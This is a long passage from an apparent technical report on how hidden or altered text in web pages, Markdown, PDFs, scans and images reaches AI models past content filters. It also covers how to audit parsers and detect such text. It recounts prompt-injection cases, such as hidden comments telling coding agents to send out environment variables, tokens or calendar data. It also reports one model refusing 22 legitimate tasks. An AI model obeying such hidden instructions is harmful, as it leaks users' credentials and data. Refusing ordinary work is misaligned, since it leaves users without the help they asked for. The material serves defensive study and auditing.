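Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. A few zero-width characters inside a word can stop a filter from matching it. Tag characters correspond to English letters and punctuation, so a string of them can spell out an invisible sentence. Variation selectors, which normally select the form of a symbol, can also encode a message. Direction controls change the order in which text appears on screen.

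These characters are part of the text, so they can survive copying from a web page into a Word file. A filter can find them by their character codes without rendering the page. But a filter that deletes them before checking the text creates its own parser differential if the model still receives the original. For example, the model could receive a sentence written in tag characters that the filter never checked.

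Deleting invisible characters from both the filter's copy and the model's copy also damages legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width character to separate letters within a word, Arabic and Hebrew documents may need direction controls, and the flag emoji for Scotland contains tag characters. Nakibly and Babo looked for invisible characters in the READMEs of the two million most popular projects on GitHub and found them in 1,777. They decoded every case by hand, and almost all were ordinary emoji, correct spelling in Persian or Arabic, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Only one was an instruction to an AI model reading the README to praise a particular contributor's work.

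### Pages that change with the visitor

With a live web page, the filter and the model may receive different files. A browser or other program normally identifies itself when it requests a page, and the server also sees the network address the request came from. The site can use either to send one page to people and another to software, which is called cloaking.

Suppose a filter downloads the library's notice and approves it, and a minute later an AI agent opens the same address. A site that recognises the agent can send it a version with an extra instruction. The filter and the agent could then receive different text even if they used the same parser with the same settings. Comparing the extracted text with a screenshot wouldn't reveal the switch if both came from the filter's visit.

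Sites also vary pages for ordinary reasons, such as choosing a language from the visitor's location, sending a simpler layout to phones, or showing an article only to subscribers. A difference between two downloads is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The filter doesn't have to judge whether a difference is an attack if it checks the copy the model will receive instead of downloading its own.

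### HTML comments

HTML comments let programmers leave notes in a page without showing them to visitors. They also work in Markdown, which many sites turn into HTML for display. An AI agent often receives the Markdown file itself, including any comments.

In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with Skills, which are documents that describe an agent's tools and how to use them. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to format some code and gave them a Skill for the task. With a clean Skill, both models behaved normally. The researchers then added a hidden comment with instructions to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), read credential files and send data to an outside address. Both models named at least one of the tools for doing so. When given a short instruction to treat Skills as untrusted, they stopped and reported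 the hidden text.

This very small test used one request and recorded a yes or no for each model in each condition. It counted an attack as successful if the model named a dangerous tool, whether or not anything ran. The test shows that a comment can reach a model and affect its plans, but it can't give a success rate.

Nakibly and Babo provide a better estimate, based on attacks people had posted. They searched 142.7 million GitHub bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. After they excluded routine markers left by software, 4.9 million contained hidden text. Of these, 2,281 had text meant for an AI agent, and 43 were attacks. That is about one attack for every 114,000 items with hidden text, although their classifiers may have missed some.

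One of the 43 attacks was in a bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The visible text was an ordinary complaint about a crash. The hidden comment contained instructions for the project's agent for finding duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where it could leak. The report and its hidden comment were still online in November 2026, as were 33 of the other attacks.

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five recent models with mock tools that did nothing. GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight of the attacks fully or partly, and the other four models carried out none. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 cases, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. With the comments removed, no model carried out any attack, though Opus still refused six times. Each model tried each item only once, and real agents may have other instructions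 and safeguards.

Nakibly and Babo cite a study by Khodayari and colleagues that found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 13 per million. People's motives for adding them included disrupting AI systems, improving someone's reputation, protecting content and identifying bots. Google's threat intelligence team reported a similar mix of motives, with more malicious attempts in early 2026 than in late 2025. These figures don't measure how often an agent read or obeyed the injected text.

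Removing every comment would defend effectively against the GitHub attacks, but it would also break things that projects rely on. Two thirds of the 2,281 items were projects' messages to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had already claimed a task. Others told contributors' agents to leave certain sections for a human to complete. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend deleting hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what a project's own members and bots write.

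GitHub records who posted each item, but the poster may not have written the hidden text. GitHub copies a project's template, including its comments, into new reports and proposed changes. In 60% of the 13,141 items that the classifiers had marked as possible findings, all the hidden text came from such templates. A filter for Word files has less reliable information about who wrote the text, because whoever sends the file can change the author's name in its properties.

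## Where character recognition and extracted text disagree in scans and page images

If a PDF contains only a scanned picture of a page, a person can read it but text extraction returns nothing. OCR software can add a text layer, and the file then has two versions of its words, one in the picture and one in the layer. Either version can contain words that the other lacks.

### Words that exist only in the picture

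A filter that extracts text misses the poster in the library notice, but a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can read it. Screenshots, rubber stamps and handwriting can cause the same mismatch.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian mention that many document systems extract text where they can and use OCR as a fallback. This works if a scanned page has no text layer, because the empty result shows that something is missing. A page with a little text is more dangerous. If the scanning software adds a page number as ordinary text, extraction returns "Page 1", and a system that runs OCR only on pages without text skips this one. The filter then approves the page after checking only the page number, and a model that receives the page image reads everything else unscreened.

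### How a searchable scan gets its text

To make a scan searchable, OCR software recognises the characters of each word in the picture and records the word's position. It then writes the characters into the PDF at the same positions, usually in the mode that paints no glyphs. Murray notes that a reader can still select text in this mode. When someone searches for a word, the viewer finds it in the invisible text and highlights that part of the page, so the picture itself seems searchable. Some programs instead put ordinary text behind the picture.

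Invisible text is therefore normal in scans. In an archive of scanned letters, nearly all the machine-readable text may be invisible, and a filter that deleted it would leave almost nothing to search or summarise. Extractors usually return invisible text. In Liu and Ming's tests, nine of the ten programs that both draw and extract text returned text in the no-paint mode, as did all six text pipelines. This is correct for an ordinary scan, but it means that extractors also return invisible sentences planted in a file.

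The CrackedPDFs benchmark includes a detector that uses text in this mode as one of its signals. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated all their harmless base files as ordinary documents with visible text and deliberately left out scans, so their results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a searchable scan.

### One invoice with three wrong text layers

Suppose the library receives a scanned invoice for new shelves. The picture shows $1,200 for the shelves, $80 for delivery and a total of $1,280. The table shows three ways the text layer could differ.

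| Version | Shelves | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | $1,200 | $80 | $1,280 |
| Misread layer | $1,200 | $80 | $1,230 |
| Stale layer | $1,450 | $80 | $1,530 |
| Altered layer | $7,200 | $80 | $7,280 |

In the misread layer, the OCR software misread an 8 as a 3. The stale layer comes from an earlier version of the invoice. The supplier lowered the price and put a new page image into the same PDF, but didn't run OCR again. In the altered layer, someone deliberately changed the figures but not the page image.

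An employee who opens the file sees $1,280 in every case. An assistant that works from extracted text reports one of the other totals, and nothing in its answer shows where the number came from. A filter that uses the same extractor receives the same wrong number and won't catch it by searching for commands. Checking whether the amounts add up to the total would catch the misread total, but not the stale or altered figures, which do add up.

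Redaction can also leave a stale text layer. If someone covers a name in the page image with a black box but doesn't change the OCR text, the name is still in the file, and a model that receives the extracted text can repeat it.

The same invoice could also produce different answers depending on the length of the file containing it. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini 3's web chat was the web service whose behaviour changed with document length, exposing none of their 25 gaps at 80 pages but 21 at 120. If the service treats scans the same way, it would read the picture when the invoice arrives alone and the text layer when the invoice comes at the end of a long bundle.

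### Why two programs read the same picture differently

Running OCR again would replace the stale and altered text layers, but the new text could contain new errors. It may also differ from what another OCR engine or a vision-language model reads in the same image. Thienpreecha and Subramanian list layout, font, colour, resolution and scanning artefacts among the factors that can change the result, but didn't measure their effects.

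Resolution determines how many pixels each character gets. A digit in ten-point type is about 29 pixels high at 300 dots per inch, but only about 7 at 72. At the lower resolution, an 8 and a 3 may differ by a few grey pixels, and a decimal point can disappear. Two programs can render the same PDF at different resolutions before reading it. Vision-language models also misread small digits. *Reasoning-OCR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about text in images, includes a case in which a model read a small "28.88" as "28.86".

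Many OCR engines first convert the picture to black and white, so contrast affects which text they detect. Pale grey print may turn white in one engine and black in another, depending on each engine's threshold. A model that receives the original colours may read a faint line that the filter's engine has erased.

Cropping can hide words from one program but not another. A PDF can define a CropBox, the part of the page that a viewer should display, and Murray points out that viewers that apply it don't show text outside it. But some software extracts the scanned picture from the file instead of drawing the page, so it also gets the part that the CropBox hides. Word can cause the same problem, because by default it keeps the cropped-out parts of a picture in the file.

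Rotation can also cause recognition errors. A PDF can store an image sideways with an instruction to rotate the page for display, and software that ignores the instruction runs recognition on sideways letters. Some pages also mix text directions, such as a page containing a table with vertical headings. An engine that detects direction once per page may read the body correctly but garble the headings. *Reasoning-OCR* lists small text and text in several orientations as areas where models need to improve.

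An OCR engine's language setting determines which characters and words it looks for. An engine set to English may turn a Russian sentence into a string of similar-looking Latin letters. A filter would probably find nothing recognisable in that string, while a multilingual model could read the original sentence from the image. Settings can also affect numbers. Software set to English number formats may read the full stop in a German invoice total of "1.280,00" as a decimal point.

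When an OCR engine can't read a word, it often returns visibly garbled characters, whereas a vision-language model may supply a believable but wrong value. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a study of damaged identity cards, receipts and invoices, describes Qwen2.5-VL-7B reporting values that weren't in the image and GPT-4o having trouble recognising that something covered part of the text. Both models are now old, so these examples illustrate the kind of error better than its current frequency. OCR errors can also mislead language models that work from the extracted text, and *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers that resulted.

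### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Services often shrink large images to save computing time before passing them to a model. If the filter inspects the upload at full size, the two process different images, so even a perfect OCR engine can't protect the model.

Shrinking an image before the model reads it usually removes text. Small print on an invoice may be legible in the upload but not in the reduced copy, so the filter reads payment terms that the model misses. Shrinking can also make text appear. Each pixel in the reduced copy combines several from the original, so a pattern that looks like texture at full size can turn into letters.

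*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated image-scaling attacks on several Google products, including the Gemini CLI, the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In the main demonstration, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image to the Gemini CLI. The reduced copy contained an instruction, and the agent sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. Another product, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the full-size image while the model received the reduced one.

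The agent could send the data because its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action without asking the user. According to a secondhand summary of the news article *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, Google acknowledged the findings but didn't class them as a vulnerability in its default configuration, since the user has to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits used the Zapier connection's default configuration, which turned confirmation off. Both accounts may be right, because they seem to refer to the defaults of different components, and in either case the model received words that the user couldn't see.

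Trail of Bits advises services to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, to show users the exact image the model receives, and to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. The Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) presents the same work and also covers other processing steps, such as dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

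The demonstrations compared a user with a model and didn't include a filter. A later study by Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, comes closer to including one. They gave the same model each image at 512 by 512 pixels and again after shrinking, and counted a success only if the model failed to report the hidden text at full size but reported it in the small copy. In those cases, a filter that used the same model but inspected the larger image would miss the text that the model reported from the smaller one.

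Across 300 images and four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% when the small copy was 64 pixels wide. It fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. An invoice shrunk to 64 pixels would be illegible, so the highest figure is a stress test result and weak evidence about document services. Zhao and colleagues optimised the images for 64 pixels and reused them at the other sizes, so images designed for 336 pixels might succeed more than 5.60% of the time at that size.

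The models reported the hidden text much more often than they acted on it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in about 68% of runs and took a relevant harmful action in 4%. GPT-4o reported it in about 30% and took such an action in just under 4%. The two models also took such actions in about 2% of baseline runs, so the images added roughly two percentage points.

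Blurring or compressing the image before the model received it made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. A check that compared the full-size image with nine smaller versions rejected images when text appeared consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. This reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean images. After the attackers adapted to the check, the attack succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 42.5% without it.

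### When the model receives both the picture and the text

Some services give the model the page image and the extracted text together. In *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adding OCR text to page images raised the share of correct answers by 13 to 16 percentage points, and an exact text layer roughly doubled that gain. The text didn't help with charts and figures, and sometimes made the answers worse. In these tests the image and the text described the same page, so the results don't show what a model does when the image shows $1,280 and the text layer contains $7,280.

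Other comparisons have mixed results on whether OCR text or page images are more useful. In *PILAR* (2026), a study of question answering over document collections, the model relied much more on OCR text than on page images, and adding images to the text didn't improve its answers. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), inputs that included images led to better results than text alone on two document collections, although errors in the study's OCR may explain part of the difference.

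In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) paired images, including document pages, with text passages that supported a different answer. They then blurred the image or replaced words in the passage. Qwen3.5-4B tended to give the image's answer when the document page was clean, but mild blur was enough to make it favour the text.

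They found that a simple formula predicts these shifts:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the image's. The terms e_T and e_V measure how far the text and the image each shift the model's preference on their own, with positive values favouring the text's answer. The coefficients β_T and β_V measure how much weight the model gives each source when it has both, and π₀ is its preference before it receives either.

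In the invoice example, using invented numbers, suppose both weights are 1 and π₀ is 0. If the text layer contributes +3 and a sharp picture contributes −4, s is −1 and the model gives the altered total with a probability of about 27%. If a poor scan weakens the picture's contribution to −1, s rises to +2 and the probability to about 88%. A wrong text layer should therefore do the most damage in a bad scan, where a person would also find it hardest to check.

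The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the four models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source accounted for 45% to 61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources. But all four were small open models, and the passages weren't OCR layers.

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang found in *Which Source Wins?* (2026) that the balance between text and images also depends on the task. When an image of one arithmetic problem accompanied the text of another, five of six open models moved further away from damaged text than from damaged images. When charts contradicted written reports, all six moved further away from damaged charts than from damaged reports, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. In the chart tests, they told the models that the sources conflicted and that neither had priority, which a user with an altered invoice wouldn't think to do.

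Liu and Ming's tests of commercial services don't settle the question either, because a model that repeated the wrong text may have received the page image and relied on the text instead, or may never have received an image.

No published experiment seems to cover the invoice case directly. A good one would change a single amount in the text layer of ordinary searchable scans, confirm that the model received both versions, and record which amount it reported and whether it mentioned the disagreement. It should also vary the prompt, because a service can tell the model which source to trust. For example, *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), a study of historical documents, gave a model a faulty transcription with the page image and asked it to correct the text using the image as a guide.

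## Finding out what text each layer receives

Neither a parser's reputation nor a model's name is enough to tell a team whether its filter covers its model. The team has to find out what each of them receives from the same file. An audit has six steps:

1. List every route by which a document can reach the model.
2. For each route, record which parser and version the filter uses, which ones the ingestion stack uses, and what happens when either parser fails.
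3. Send the same test files along every route and save the filter's input and the model's input, where the software allows it.
4. Where a service doesn't reveal the model's input, put canaries in the test files and ask questions whose answers depend on them.
5. Compare the results for each file, looking first for anything that reached the model but not the filter.
6. Repeat the tests after updates.

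### Routes, parsers and fallbacks

Suppose the library sets up an assistant to answer questions about its documents. Staff upload files through a form, members of the public email them, and a program imports a shared folder every night. Some staff also upload documents to a public chatbot without telling anyone. The library's record might look like this:

| Route | Filter receives | Model receives | If the usual parser fails |
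|---|---|---|---|
| Upload form | PyPDF text | the original PDF, through a provider's API | the filter approves the file |
| Email | PyPDF text | the same PyPDF text | an employee checks the file |
| Shared folder | nothing | Docling text | the import program runs OCR |
| Public chatbot | nothing | unknown | unknown |

The library can find faults here without sending any test files. Two routes have no filter, and the upload form lets through any file that PyPDF can't read. The record should also include version numbers, because a parser's output can change between releases, as pandoc's did for text boxes in Word files.

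Fallbacks are easy to overlook because they usually produce no error message. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. According to its May 2026 documentation, it used a model's own PDF processing if there was any and otherwise ran Mistral's OCR. It had also retired one of its PDF parsers and redirected requests for it to another parser. A program that requested the old parser would have kept running, but the text it got back might have changed.

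### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now describe sending a model both the text and the page images of a PDF, at least through their own APIs. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* as of November 2026, the API extracts both and gives them to any model that can read images. Anthropic's *PDF support* (November 2026) describes turning each page into an image and supplying it with the page's extracted text. According to Google's *Document understanding* (October 2026), Gemini reads the pages as images, and Gemini 3 models also receive the text embedded in the file.

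On these routes, the model can receive the white line about parking through the text and the poster through the image. A filter that checks only the text or only the image doesn't check everything the model can receive.

Lowering the detail of page images may not remove the extracted text from what the model receives. OpenAI lets developers choose the image detail, which defaults to high for GPT-5.6 and later models and low for earlier ones, but the API includes the extracted text at every detail level. Google's *Media resolution* lists embedded text with the low, medium and high settings for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, but not with the default setting. This may only be a gap in the table, but a team that uses the default would need to test whether the model receives the text.

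Other file formats lose their images. OpenAI and Google, for example, pass on only the text of a Word file, so the model wouldn't receive the poster in the library's Word notice. OpenAI suggests converting such files to PDF first to keep charts and diagrams. A team that does this adds another program to its ingestion stack and has to include it in the audit.

For spreadsheets, OpenAI's API reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model to the final input. A filter that inspects the upload can't check this summary in advance because it isn't in the file.

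The documentation is less helpful about cloud companies that host the same models. In May 2026, Anthropic warned in its documentation that one interface on Amazon's Bedrock platform extracted only the text of a PDF unless the developer turned on citations, a feature that links answers to passages in the document. A developer who turned it on for better references would also have started sending page images to the model. A filter that checked only text, which had been enough before, would then have begun to miss words in pictures. The November version of the page no longer mentions this, so it is unclear whether Bedrock's behaviour changed. Google Cloud's *Document understanding*, a guide to using Gemini through Google's business platform, covers image resolution but not whether the model also receives embedded text.

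An error message can sometimes supply missing information about how a service processes a file. Alabdullah (2025) sent a PDF of about 20 pages to GPT-4.1 through Microsoft's Azure and got an error about sending 20 images when the limit was 10. He hadn't sent any images, so Azure was evidently making them from the PDF or extracting them. A Microsoft moderator replied that a 160-page PDF containing only text had worked, which suggests that a file's contents affected how Azure processed it. Both posts are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how Azure works today.

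### Saving inputs and sending canaries

A team that runs its own parser can save the exact text that goes to the filter and to the model. It should save each text just before the filter or model receives it, after any program that removes headers, deletes unusual characters or splits the document into passages, because text saved straight after extraction may differ from what the model receives.

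With a closed service, the team has to infer from the model's answers what text it received. The parking line would be a poor canary because a model might guess that parking is free on Fridays. An invented code is better, since a model that repeats it almost certainly received it. Each hiding place needs its own code, and the team needs a control file that looks the same but contains no canaries.

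Some canaries should be visible, because hidden ones don't show when an extractor drops text that a reader can see. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes an equipment manual with a pressure limit outside the main body of the Word file. An extractor that reads only the body drops the limit, and nothing in the model's summary shows that it is missing. Extractors for Word files can also drop headers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions.

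The canary's length can also matter. In Liu and Ming's tests, the model service Kimi K2.6 removed most standalone hidden paragraphs but often passed on a few hidden characters attached to a visible code on the same line. A test that used only hidden paragraphs would have made the service look much safer than it was.

The question should be one that a user might ask, such as "What is the review code?" Asking whether the file contains hidden text may change how the model treats it. A task can also serve as a canary. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz with an extra problem in the PDF's invisible text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. The test was too small and informal to give a rate, but one correct answer shows that the problem reached the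 assistant.

A missing canary is much weaker evidence, because the model may have received the code and not mentioned it, or mentioned it only in some trials. In a RAG system, the search step may not have selected the passage containing the code, and a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

Token counts can help a team check whether hidden text reached a model. Tokens are the units in which models process text and providers charge for it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic count a PDF's extracted text as well as its page images. A team can send two PDFs that look identical, one of them with a long hidden passage, and compare the input counts. If the count is higher for the file with the passage, the passage probably reached the model, even if the answer doesn't mention it. The comparison can't show which words arrived, and it may not work with Gemini, because Google doesn't charge for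 text extracted from PDFs.

### Seven services in March 2026

Liu and Ming used canaries of this kind to test seven commercial services through their official APIs. They put each of their 25 extraction gaps into one-page documents with harmless false claims or answers. In the summary tests, they gave the model a short news article and asked for a summary of two or three sentences. They counted an attack as successful if the summary repeated a claim that wasn't on the page. They checked every success by hand and excluded summaries that only warned about hidden text.

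In the stricter question tests, a page might show the review code "LARK-27" while its extracted text contained a longer code, and an attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly the longer one. Some gaps suited both kinds of test and others only one, which made 36 combinations of gap and test. Liu and Ming ran each combination ten times on each service.

They also ran 1,260 controls that removed the gap but kept the visible page and the prompt. None produced the false claim or answer, so the models weren't guessing the codes, and the scoring wasn't counting ordinary answers as successes.

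The table gives the number of gaps that each service exposed, along with the results for the same companies' web chats.

| Service | Gaps exposed by API, of 25 | Gaps exposed in web chat, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

(The Qwen results come from two different models, Qwen-Long by API and Qwen 3.5 in web chat. The zero for Gemini holds only for shorter files.)

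Liu and Ming counted a gap as exposed if any of the ten trials succeeded. This lenient rule made little difference, because of the 169 pairings of a service with a test that succeeded at least once, 161 succeeded in eight or more trials.

Even so, ten successes in ten trials don't mean that the text will get through every time. A service that passed it on only 75% of the time would still do so ten times in a row in about 6% of tests, since 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056. Liu and Ming used the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of underlying rates that fit an observed result. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is

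n / (n + 1.96²).

For ten successes in ten trials, the interval runs from 10/13.84, or 72%, to 100%. For eight successes in ten, it runs from 49% to 94%.

By the same calculation, if a canary never appears in ten trials, its true rate of appearance could still be as high as 28%. It takes a hundred trials without an appearance to bring the upper end of the interval below 4%. Ten trials would often miss the hidden Word text that GPT-5.5's API returned only occasionally. The intervals also assume a constant rate, which won't hold if the provider changes its parser during the test.

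The answers alone don't show whether the models had page images to check the text against, but the documentation helps. In May 2026, Anthropic's page already described sending the model both extracted text and page images. If its API worked the same way in March, Sonnet 4.6 repeated claims from the extracted text even though it also had an image of the page that didn't contain them. Supplying page images probably doesn't protect a model that still receives the text.

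### The same model through different routes

GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Azure. The four gaps absent on Azure involved text beyond the page, near-invisible tiny text, text with no height, and one of the reading-order files. Replacement text and most of the font problems still caused gaps there. Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps through both Anthropic's API and Bedrock, so a cloud route does not always make a measurable difference.

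Some web chats exposed more gaps than their APIs, and others exposed fewer. Sonnet 4.6 exposed 19 gaps in web chat and 15 through the API. If the library tested Claude through the API but its staff used the web chat, the audit would miss at least four gaps.

The route a file takes to a model can affect the text the model receives more than the choice of model does. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in ability, but all three exposed the same 15 gaps. Liu and Ming conclude that the software that prepares the PDF explains this result better than the models do. They couldn't inspect that software, but such a close match would be surprising if the models themselves had been filtering the text.

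GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each exposed 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three that GPT-5.5 no longer exposed were among the four that disappeared on Azure. This looks like a narrow change to how the service handles oddly sized or positioned text. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at recognising false claims, and a team that upgraded for that reason would still face 18 of the 21 gaps.

Running a model locally doesn't remove the problem, because the application still has to extract text from the PDF. Liu and Ming found 16 gaps with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio, which timed out on three more files. In these tests they could inspect the model's input directly, so they counted a gap if the wrong text was in it. For the commercial services, they counted a gap only if the wrong text appeared in an answer. The totals are therefore not quite comparable, because the commercial services may have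 received more of the wrong text than appeared in their answers.

All these numbers come from a sample that may be out of date. Liu and Ming reported their findings to the seven companies before submitting the paper, and any of the companies may have changed its software since. No one seems to have published a retest of the 25 gaps on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Howard's quiz suggests that invisible PDF text was still reaching Claude and Codex in November 2026, but it covers only one kind of hidden text.

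### Identifying a parser from its mistakes

Parsers make different mistakes on the same difficult file, so a team can use a service's mistakes to work out which parser it resembles. This is called fingerprinting. One test file is rarely enough, because several parsers may return the same text from it. A second file that causes a different kind of mistake can distinguish them.

LangChain's loaders are a good example. PyPDF and PyMuPDF returned the same text from a file in which a hidden suffix followed a visible code. The jumbled "ABC" page separated them, because PyPDF returned glyph names and PyMuPDF returned "CAB". Liu and Ming found that these two files were enough to separate all seven of the loaders they tested. (PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner returned the same letters from both, so separating those two must depend on a finer detail, such as spacing.)

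In Liu and Ming's main test, a four-page file distinguished all 16 stacks. The pages tested a false ToUnicode map, the order of text in three columns, and two ways of handling incomplete fonts. Two parsers might agree on any one page, but no two agreed on all four.

This worked because Liu and Ming already knew which stacks were in the test. A closed service may use a parser outside the set, or it may run a familiar parser and then clean up the text, split it into passages or replace some of it with OCR. If its output matches PyPDF's on four pages, we can safely conclude only that it behaves like PyPDF on those pages. It may differ on others, and the match doesn't identify the PyPDF version.

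A product's name or its description of its own work can also mislead. Liu and Ming found that Adobe's desktop Acrobat and its online extraction service each exposed gaps that the other didn't. In one test, Kimi's web chat displayed a step that used PyPDF2 to read the file, but its final answer didn't match that step.

A fingerprint can help a team choose a parser for its filter when it has no better information. The team would still need to check the choice with other files, since a parser that only resembles the model's may miss the text that matters. Fingerprints are more reliable for detecting change. If a service has given the same output for the four-page file for months and then gives a different one, its ingestion stack has probably changed, even if its release notes don't mention it.

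### Comparing the results and testing again

For each canary, the team can record whether the filter and the model received it:

| Filter | Model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The filter had a chance to check it |
| no | yes | It reached the model unscreened |
| yes | no | It may cause a false alarm, or the model received it but didn't mention it |
| no | no | A hidden canary probably got lost on both routes; a visible one points to an omission |

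The second row is the most urgent. The third needs more trials before anyone treats it as harmless, especially if the service is closed. The team should also compare word order, which can differ even when the words match.

A parser error needs its own entry in the results, with a note of whether the model still received the file.

The test set should contain an ordinary short document, a long one, a scan and each office format the team accepts. The long document is needed because some services treat long files differently, as Gemini's web chat did. Canaries also work inside realistic documents. Liu and Ming moved 14 of their gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked, and at least one of six text pipelines recovered each marker.

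The team should rerun the tests whenever it changes a parser, a model, a cloud provider or a setting such as citations. Providers can change their software without telling customers, so the four-page file and a few canaries are also worth sending on a schedule, perhaps every week. If the team saves the raw answers with the date, the route and the model's name, it can find out when a difference first appeared and which documents the model has read since then.

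## Detecting hidden or altered text before the model reads it

A team can use an audit to learn which kinds of hidden text can get past its filter, but to find hidden text in incoming files, the filter has to check every file. It can run a classifier on the extracted text, inspect the file's structure, or compare the text with the drawn page. These checks take from a fraction of a second to more than a minute per file, and the slower ones don't always catch more.

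### What extracted text leaves out

When the filter receives the library notice as plain text, it can't tell that the parking line was white. The extractor usually drops the position, size and font along with the colour, a loss that Thienpreecha and Subramanian call flattening. A better classifier can't make up for this loss, because a file with the same line visible produces exactly the same text.

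Flattening also causes false alarms. Murray notes that his own paper quotes many prompts in visible text, so a check that reads only the text would probably flag it. The same check would probably flag a news article that quotes the hidden passages in Matthew Elliott's court filings.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three general-purpose detectors on the extracted text of 10,000 real résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. One hundred of the résumés contained hidden text.

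| Detector | How it works | Résumés with hidden text found, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | A classifier trained on known attacks | 5 | 6 |
| PromptArmor | Asks a language model whether the text contains an injection | 7 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | A language model fine-tuned to react to injected instructions | 87 | more than 9,000 |

DataSentinel found most of the hidden text only because it flagged nearly every résumé, as its reported precision and recall imply. The other two detectors rarely flagged anything. Most hidden text in résumés is data injection, and a hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one.

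Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 résumés from those that both of their own detectors had flagged, then confirmed them by hand. The table therefore can't be used to compare the other three detectors with theirs, but it does show how little those three found from the text alone.

### Adding evidence from the file

Thienpreecha and Subramanian built the CrackedPDFs benchmark to test whether a detector does better when it also has evidence from the file's structure. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and worksheets, from fourteen templates. They turned these into 29,322 files, of which 9,774 contain hidden instructions and 19,548 are harmless. The harmless files include clean originals and matched controls, which are harmless variants of the originals used to make the injected files. The controls make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising quirks of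 the software that produced the files. All versions of a document went into the same set, either training or test.

Their main detector is a hybrid. It combines the extracted words with measurements from the content stream, such as how much text is white, tiny, off the page or in the mode that paints no glyphs. The test set had 2,919 files, 973 of them injected. Thienpreecha and Subramanian scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of injected files that the detector finds):

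F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hybrid scored 0.960. PromptGuard, working from extracted text, scored 0.390. Its alerts were usually right, but it missed about three quarters of the injected files (recall 0.252). The better of two models trained on structure alone scored 0.651, and a set of fixed rules scored 0.623.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected a perfect score from a simple classifier that used only the words. Their software had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker, and the classifier had learned to recognise the marker and other stock phrases. They removed these from the text that the hybrid received, but the hybrid could still have learned subtler patterns left by the software, so its score of 0.960 may be too high.

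The hybrid also scored the injected file higher than its matched control in all 973 pairs. This result overstates the hybrid's practical accuracy, because a working filter receives one file at a time and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold. With a fixed threshold, it was right 95.9% of the time on the same pairs.

The hybrid did much worse on some kinds of attack that the researchers had held back from training. In an acrostic, the first letters of successive words or lines spell out a message. The hybrid ranked the file with the acrostic above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With microglyph steganography, another held-back kind, it ranked every pair correctly but still had a low F1 because the threshold was wrong, and a team can't correct the threshold for an attack it has never seen.

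### Why most alerts could be false

On the test set, the hybrid found 971 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms among the 1,946 harmless ones. About 93% of its alerts were correct, but a third of the test files contained an attack, and hardly any real collection has such a high share.

Let π be the share of files that contain hidden instructions, r the detector's recall and f the share of harmless files that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then

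precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

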